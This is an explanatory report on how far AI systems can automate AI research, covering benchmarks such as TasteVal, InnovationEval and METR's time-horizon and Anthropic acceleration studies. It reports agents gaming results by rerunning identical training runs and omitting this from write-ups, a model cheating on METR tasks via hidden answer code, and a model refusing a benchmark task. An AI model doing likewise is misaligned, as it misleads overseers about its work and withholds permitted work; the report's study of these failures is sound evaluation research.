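Hundreds of people contribute to a single leading model, and their changes can interfere with one another. Suppose 20 changes each improve the model when tested alone. Any of the 190 pairs might clash, and there are more than a million possible combinations. By contrast, the accounts of 20 companies don't affect one another. Parts of a large program can also interfere, but programmers can usually find the fault without a run that costs millions of dollars.

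Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, focuses on this kind of complexity. Lambert expects AI to become essential to its own development, but thinks companies will lose more of the benefit to friction as they add agents and computing power. Progress would then be closer to linear than explosive.

Part of the difficulty has little to do with how skilled AI is. Copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth copy adds little. A researcher may get a lot out of directing three or four agents, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day for them. Companies will also keep arguing over who gets the computing power.

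Lambert argues that agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and keep track of many scores at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. Lambert also saw great excitement about AutoML during a PhD between 2017 and 2022, but this software, meant to search automatically for good model designs and settings, never changed Lambert's work.

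Millidge described a related risk to Patel, that AI might excel at everything people put into a benchmark or a practice exercise and still do much worse in the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already makes models better at tasks they weren't trained on.

People can't test a million combinations either, so they guess which changes will clash, and an agent that has run thousands of small experiments may guess well. Agents have also worked together better than Lambert's essay would suggest, since OpenAI later used 10,000 of them to solve a single mathematical problem. But nobody can check a training recipe step by step, the way a computer checks a proof. In September 2026, after a podcast with an Epoch AI researcher, Lambert stressed in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* how uncertain they both were about where AI was heading.

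Some of the engineering is also hard for AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents did very well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. So the common view that ideas are hard for AI and execution is easy is too simple.

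### Why practitioners still disagree

In interviews by Field and colleagues, people at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Exceptions included a professor who expected AI to search an enormous range of training choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

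Company researchers said that every couple of years they had seen confident objections proved wrong inside their laboratories. This is evidence, and outsiders can't see some of it. But participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies with investors to impress have reason to exaggerate. Field and colleagues measured the split only roughly. They used Anthropic's Claude to sort the interviews into positions, and one person did the rest of the classification alone.

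New evidence may not bring the two sides together, because each can explain why the trend it expects will soon resume. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI's trouble with operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign that AI lacks general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools. When AI takes over more research tasks, the person who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

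Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill disagree even about the order in which AI will master different kinds of work. These are their forecasts, as 张 reports them, in years from September 2026.

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do a remote office worker's job, including complex month-long projects | About 1, with uneven skills | 3 | About 1, or 2 if it has to work through a web browser |
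| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 | 2 | 5–10 |
| AI beats the top experts at all work done on a computer | 3–4 | About 5 | 5–10 |

Millidge expects the gain in research a year before AI can do the job of a general office worker, because real jobs contain so many odd little tasks. Schulman expects AI to do the office job shortly before the gain in research, and considers AI research relatively easy for AI because it involves so much code and mathematics. O'Neill expects AI to do the office job several years before the gain in research, and thinks automating AI research is more or less equivalent to superintelligence.

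The milestones in the first two rows aren't strictly comparable, since one is about AI doing a job and the other is about people getting more done. O'Neill expects a long wait mainly because he would still have to absorb all the results himself and choose the next experiment. That would limit his productivity even if the agents had become better than him at choosing experiments.

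## How does AI compare with human researchers in tests?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made an influential early comparison in November 2024. Its test, RE-Bench, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research problems, such as writing a faster kernel. Each problem came with a starting solution, a machine with between one and six H100 chips, and a program that scored every attempt. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained much more from extra time. With eight hours they were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

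Agents have since become better at using a long time budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites a METR study from July 2026 in which agents were nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers at optimizing a measured result. In *TasteVal*'s own tests, which gave models 40 hours of chip time, 21% of GPT-5's attempts were still improving after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model.

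A high score on RE-Bench could come from good ideas or from fast programming. TasteVal separates the two.

### Choosing the next experiment

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides research taste into two parts: choosing a problem and choosing how to work on it. TasteVal tests only the second part. It gives people and models a fixed problem and compares how well they choose experiments and learn from the results.

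Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch, so that nobody could find the solutions online. They keep the details secret but describe a similar task they didn't use. In that task, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet each language counts equally towards the final loss. A natural first experiment is to give every language the same share, about 55 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. After that, the researcher might filter out cookie notices and spam, or repeat the Zulu text less often. Chip time is limited, so the order in which the researcher tries these ideas matters.

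The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, whether a person or a model was giving the instructions, so a model couldn't beat the experts by being a better programmer.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each model's score on a task is its average over six attempts. This makes the comparison fairly demanding for the model, because its average attempt is measured against the best of about three human attempts.

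Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = (chip hours the expert needed to reach a score) ÷ (chip hours the model needed to reach the same score)

This score is the final score of whichever side did worse. For the newest models, the calculation first compares the new model with the older Claude Opus 5.0, then compares Opus 5.0 with the experts.

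The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. At that rate it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took the best expert 40. The multiplier's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, so its multiplier covers only seven. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, mostly for the expert's pay.

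A small lead in score can produce a large multiplier, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model's results were 2.3 times as good. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 5%. A model whose scores were only about 5% higher throughout would pass the expert's final score at around hour 20, and its multiplier would be 2. This may help to explain why two measures of the best models have grown at different rates. Their compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

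The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Using a fixed Coder could have handicapped the models, since they had only a partial view of each experiment. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, so using the Coder made little difference. They didn't run the same check on people. An expert who would normally catch a mistake by reading the code couldn't do so here, so the restriction may have hurt the experts more than the models.

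TasteVal's main weakness is that its tasks come with a clear, reliable score, usually available within ten minutes, while researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the score. Still, both multipliers fell by more than half, which suggests that much of the models' skill depends on knowing how their work is scored.

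Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data as a test, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden test. Cindy Wu had objected to Patel's argument by saying that defining a good score is the hard part of AI research, and these models were at least beginning to do some of that work.

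### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires much more. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first trial, in which agents had to develop a new post-training method as good as one that people had recently published. The agents had never seen that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and had no internet access.

In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, the model learns little more from a failed attempt than that it failed. SDPO also gives the model feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and calculates which tokens the model would have favoured if it had seen that feedback. Training then moves the model towards those choices.

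GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on. They had to work on their own, from finding an idea to writing up the results. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it knew, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training time and counted only the gain that came from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved essentially no gain; the full report (Owen, 2026) puts it at 2%.

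Both agents claimed more than this. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even though nothing has improved. The agents' transcripts show that both recognized the problem but went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

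By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did the older Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble both finding the idea and implementing it.

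InnovationEval has tested agents on only one innovation so far, and no person attempted the task under the same conditions. It also compares agents with SDPO, a human method already known to work. Suppose fifty teams look for a better training method and one of them finds something as good as SDPO. A model as capable as a typical team would fail the test 98% of the time. The agents' failure to match SDPO shows that they can't reliably produce a good new method, which is also true of most human researchers.

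### Why the two tests seem to disagree

In October 2026, AI did better than the experts at choosing experiments in one test, but fell far short of a published piece of research in another. The two tests differ in nearly every respect.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The problem, the scoring and the agent that writes the code | The goal, the existing method to beat and the budget |
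| The AI's part | Designing experiments and interpreting the results | Everything from the first idea to the write-up |
| Score | Chip time needed to match the expert's result | Share of SDPO's gain |
| Openness | A known method, well chosen, can win | The method has to be new to the model |
| Human standard | Best of about three attempts on each task | One successful published method |
| Chip time per attempt | 40 hours | 3,000 hours |
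| Main models | 20 models, up to Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 |

The age of the models explains some of the gap. Opus 5.5, the model that clearly beat TasteVal's experts, wasn't in the InnovationEval trial, and the multiplier doubles every three months, so a small difference in age matters a great deal. But Fable 5.1 took part in both. It was about 1.7 times as efficient as the experts on TasteVal, though the interval was wide enough to include a result below theirs, and on InnovationEval it couldn't reproduce a method it had probably read about.

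A more important difference is how much originality each task requires. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined several known methods, and a few changed one of the parts. None contained a part that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined methods and 8% changed a part. Within 40 hours of chip time, the best strategy was usually to find the right combination of existing ideas, and models can now do that as well as the experts or better.

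SDPO required more than that. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that the successes of Karpathy's coding agent were also modest. They included new settings for the AdamW optimizer and even a different random seed, the number that determines the random parts of a training run. Karpathy said the changes were real but not yet groundbreaking research, and he found that agents were timid with open-ended ideas.

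TasteVal also limits how much some of the models' faults can affect their scores. An auditing agent looked for submissions that broke the rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn threw them out after people confirmed the violations. The final score came from data that the model couldn't see, so a model that misread its results could lose time but couldn't raise its score by claiming better ones. In InnovationEval, the agents had to judge for themselves whether a method worked and then report the result honestly, which they often failed to do.

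So the two results are compatible, because a model can be very efficient at improving a given score and still be unable to turn an idea for a new method into a reliable result. The results would conflict if AI clearly beat experts at choosing experiments within a large, open project but still couldn't complete one. Neither test has measured that.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

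InnovationEval still sets a numerical target. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed this too in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents spent up to six days on each question, with open web access and thousands of dollars of computing and AI use. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results.

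The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers. According to R&D World, one scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, a "strong reject". David Africa, one of the reviewers, wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand".

The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, give examples:

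- The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the strength of poor or artificial data.
- They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- When an AI reviewer criticized their work, often for the same reasons as the human reviewers later did, they mostly added caveats to what they already had.
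- Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.
- They ignored instructions about page limits and how long to spend exploring.

These are mostly failures to manage a project, and some may be easy to fix. One reader of the essay argued that budgeting, backtracking and deciding when work is good enough depend partly on the scaffold (the software that prompts an AI model and manages its work), so a better scaffold might fix these problems without a better model. The researchers repeated the study with a second model and scaffold, but two pairings are too few to rule this out. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early idea.

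The study's biggest weaknesses are that it covers only two papers and that its reviewers may have been biased. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answer to the same question, so they may have preferred their own answer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and their reputation for taking a particular side in the debate about self-improvement, and say they recruited collaborators who didn't all share their views. Even so, bias alone doesn't easily explain two very low scores from people who know the subject well.

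How much this matters depends on how far AI can improve through tasks that a computer can score. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such tasks to bring rapid gains in efficiency but not broad self-improvement. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR has found progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Why measurement is getting harder

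METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when a model completes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at 80% of even the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond all of them, and a few results can change the estimate a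 lot.

Cheating makes test results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model found hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another case, it used its early submissions to reveal parts of a hidden test. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on whether it counted these attempts as successes, counted them as failures, or left them out.

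In November 2026, METR responded to these problems with a new set of tasks for public models, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

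In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers would want to use, and the researchers found none of the proposed tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing tests is part of METR's work, so the first task is AI research. The second is further from AI research and was included because it calls for judgement. METR's researchers are experts in the kind of tests they wanted, but they are a small group with their own preferences, and another laboratory might have found some of the proposals useful.

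Longer and more open tasks avoid some of the old problems but create others. METR has to estimate how long the longest tasks would take people, because timing skilled workers on weeks of work is slow and expensive. Open-ended work also needs human judges, who cost more than a scoring program and disagree more often. Comparing people with and without AI at their real jobs is also getting harder. METR notes that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer indicates how much work they got done.

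In January, Toner and colleagues concluded that existing tests weren't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The tests of 2026 are much closer to the real work, but the more closely a test matches that work, the fewer examples it contains. TasteVal has eight tasks, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, and InnovationEval has covered one innovation so far.

### Which parts of AI research have reached expert level?

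AI has reached expert level at improving a clear score on a small, well-defined problem, which includes choosing experiments as well as writing code. This is AI's strongest result in any of these tests. But the evidence covers attempts on a single chip, and companies train their leading models on many thousands.

Agents can also do the routine engineering of a research project, and those in Kirgis's study did it without help. Reproducing a delicate training method is harder, as the trouble with SDPO showed.

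AI's performance is more uneven at interpreting results. Good researchers can often guess how an experiment will turn out, which saves them from running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts at their tasks. The simplest forecast repeats the previous score, while even the best possible forecast would contain some errors because identical runs give different results. Models have already closed half the gap between the two and, on the current trend, would close 90% of it by October 2030. Nobody has measured how well people do at this, so the result can't be compared with expert level. Models are still behind human researchers at deciding whether an improvement is real, and the repeated runs in InnovationEval suggest that they sometimes ignore what they know about chance.

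AI models also remain worse than experts at choosing which problems to work on. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and experienced researchers rated them. The benchmark is limited to pairs on which the researchers tended to agree, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time and human researchers about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers may be wrong about which proposal would lead to a better result, so a model with better judgment than theirs could get a low score. However, the useless evaluations that models designed for METR make that explanation less likely.

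These weaknesses in judgement may not be specific to AI research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of the tasks drawn from Epoch AI's work.

No agent in these tests has invented a method comparable to good published research. TasteVal's experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that agents are worse than typical researchers. A fairer test would give several human teams the InnovationEval task, with the same 3,000 hours of chip time and no access to the SDPO paper, and count how many found something as good.

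## How much is AI speeding up research inside the laboratories?

A test score measures what an AI system can do on a set task, usually by itself. How much the system speeds up a laboratory also depends on how often researchers use it, how long they spend checking its work and what they would have done without it. An agent that can't finish a project alone may still save researchers weeks, and one that does well on every test may save them very little time if they mostly give it unimportant work.

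In July 2026 METR estimated that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that found the same improvement for $500 would be worth using. But a laboratory couldn't work out from even an exact figure how much sooner its next model will be ready, because improving a training script is only one of the things its researchers do.

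### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The most direct way to measure AI's contribution is a randomized experiment. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed AI on some and forbade it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

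That result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also been in the first trial, and they now took about 18% less time with AI. The new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers had started to avoid working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

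A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if a developer leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI shortens nine tasks from 10 hours each to 9.5, and a tenth from 20 hours to 2. Across all ten, AI saves about 20% of the time. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from usage records and staff surveys rather than experiments. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about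 4 times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The developers in METR's first trial are a reason to distrust such answers. In May 2026 METR criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in a risk report, partly for its small sample and how it framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Saving time on a task also isn't the same as producing something valuable, and METR's own survey that month distinguished between the two. If a researcher uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of forty, but would never have made it by hand, the time saved hardly advances the research.

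Writing most of the code doesn't amount to leading the research, either. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to what the researcher had actually done 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general.

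In a separate project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. None of these figures measures the share of research that Claude leads, in the sense of choosing both the goal and the method. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

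In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help, which are reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

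| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but they still failed or needed help on most tasks that would take a person a working day or less. This is compatible with OpenAI's announcement, because its intern works under direction.

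The average also combines very different success rates. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing complex inference code. If a project had 100 tasks of each kind, people would still have to do 96 of the 200, including 75 in inference, so faster monitoring would do little to finish the project sooner. A program can check whether inference code is fast and gives the right output, so quick scoring evidently isn't enough to make a task easy for AI.

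OpenAI's researchers value the help they get from AI. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for their agents. But that spending doesn't measure how much the agents add to research output.

### From eight times the code to faster progress

How much more research does a laboratory get from eight times as much code? Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, starts from a standard economic formula:

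U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output grew, β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which each researcher's productivity grew. If researchers spent half their time coding, producing eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This assumes that AI helps only with code and that each new line is as useful as an old one.

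The estimate barely changes if extra code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for the rest of the work. But research can't need code and other work in fixed proportions, which would be the strictest kind of bottleneck. If it did, researchers would have moved the time they saved on coding to the other work, and the amount of code could not have more than doubled.

The weaker assumption is that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and the gain per researcher in Kwa's more detailed model is roughly 2 times, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

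Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which AI's help with code doesn't increase. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is the gain in researchers' output and C is the increase in computing:

overall speed-up = L^0.55 × C^0.45

With computing held constant, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast. They would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's help was "well short" of doubling its pace, even though its engineers were producing several times as much code.

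### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence above starts from what researchers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead looks at how fast the resulting models improve, and it is the most thorough outside study of the question so far. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

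METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

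Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5 times.

### How to calculate an acceleration factor

An acceleration factor is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. Getting one from an index takes four steps:

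1. Test many models on many benchmarks. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.
2. Give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce all the scores. On a simple scale of this kind, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. This makes it possible to compare models that took different benchmarks.
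3. Plot the models' abilities against their dates and choose a date when the trend may have changed.
4. Fit one straight line before that date and one after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the later trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier trend, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

### What could make the factor too high

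A single large improvement can look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. In this invented example, the models had been gaining 16 points per year before the table begins.

| Months since the break | Steady pace | Steady pace with one jump | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 104 | 104 | 107 |
| 6 | 108 | 118 | 114 |
| 9 | 112 | 122 | 121 |
| 12 | 116 | 126 | 128 |
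| **Slope of the fitted line, per year** | **16** | **28** | **28** |
| **Acceleration factor** | **1.0** | **1.75** | **1.75** |

The last two columns give the same factor, but the jump doesn't show how fast the models will improve from here. Over the next three months, the models in the third column would gain 4 points and those in the fourth would gain 7.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic in 2026, when it introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model. METR, which could include unreleased models in its data, argues against a jump with no change of pace. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue for such a jump, but the unreleased ones make that hard to maintain. But dprkay found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

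The factor will also be too high if the earlier rate was underestimated. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 20 points a year instead of 15, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.45. METR considers this one possible reason why the factor for all developers is only 1.4. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.4 would be misleading rather than the 1.9.

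Benchmarks that have become too easy make errors larger in both directions. On the simple scale above, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few wrongly marked questions can noticeably change a model's ability score. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this point. An index can also cover only tasks that people can score. Epoch AI warned that an earlier acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

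### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Even an accurate estimate of how much progress has sped up doesn't identify the cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to explain the acceleration.

After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's acceleration might have the same cause as the 2024 speed-up. That speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up about two times in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at different times, Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching a second company. The lower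 figure for all developers fits this explanation, because METR's baseline would already include much of OpenAI's faster progress.

After seeing the internal data and interviewing staff, METR nevertheless guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation could be partly right.

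The 80% applies to the increase in pace, so it doesn't mean AI does 80% of the research. Suppose progress rose from 10 units a year to 20. If AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10 units, the pace without AI would be 12, and AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's result, though both depend on Anthropic's data and rough assumptions. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

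Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible. But METR admits that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which interpretation was right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant and stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

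Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In August 2026 it reported publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

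### Why a speed-up isn't a lead

These figures are good evidence that AI is contributing a lot to AI R&D, but there are no comparable figures for other work. If Claude makes AI research 1.7 times as fast and bookkeeping 3 times as fast, it speeds up bookkeeping more, but even complete records from Anthropic wouldn't show that.

Comparing speed-ups across jobs would also understate how much AI helps AI researchers, because their progress depends on chips as well as labor. By Greenblatt's formula, an AI that made researchers four times as productive would make AI progress only 2.1 times as fast unless the laboratory also got more chips. The same fourfold gain would let a bookkeeping firm, which needs hardly any computing, do four times as much work.

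## Is AI further ahead at AI research than at other work?

AI is further ahead at the easily scored parts of AI research than at most office work, but it is at least as far ahead at mathematics and is also close to expert level at routine programming. This ranking is rough because scores from different fields are hard to compare, and even scores within one field can differ widely. In late 2026 the best model scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. But Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, reports that GPT-6.2 could do only about 16% of Harvey LAB, another test of realistic legal work.

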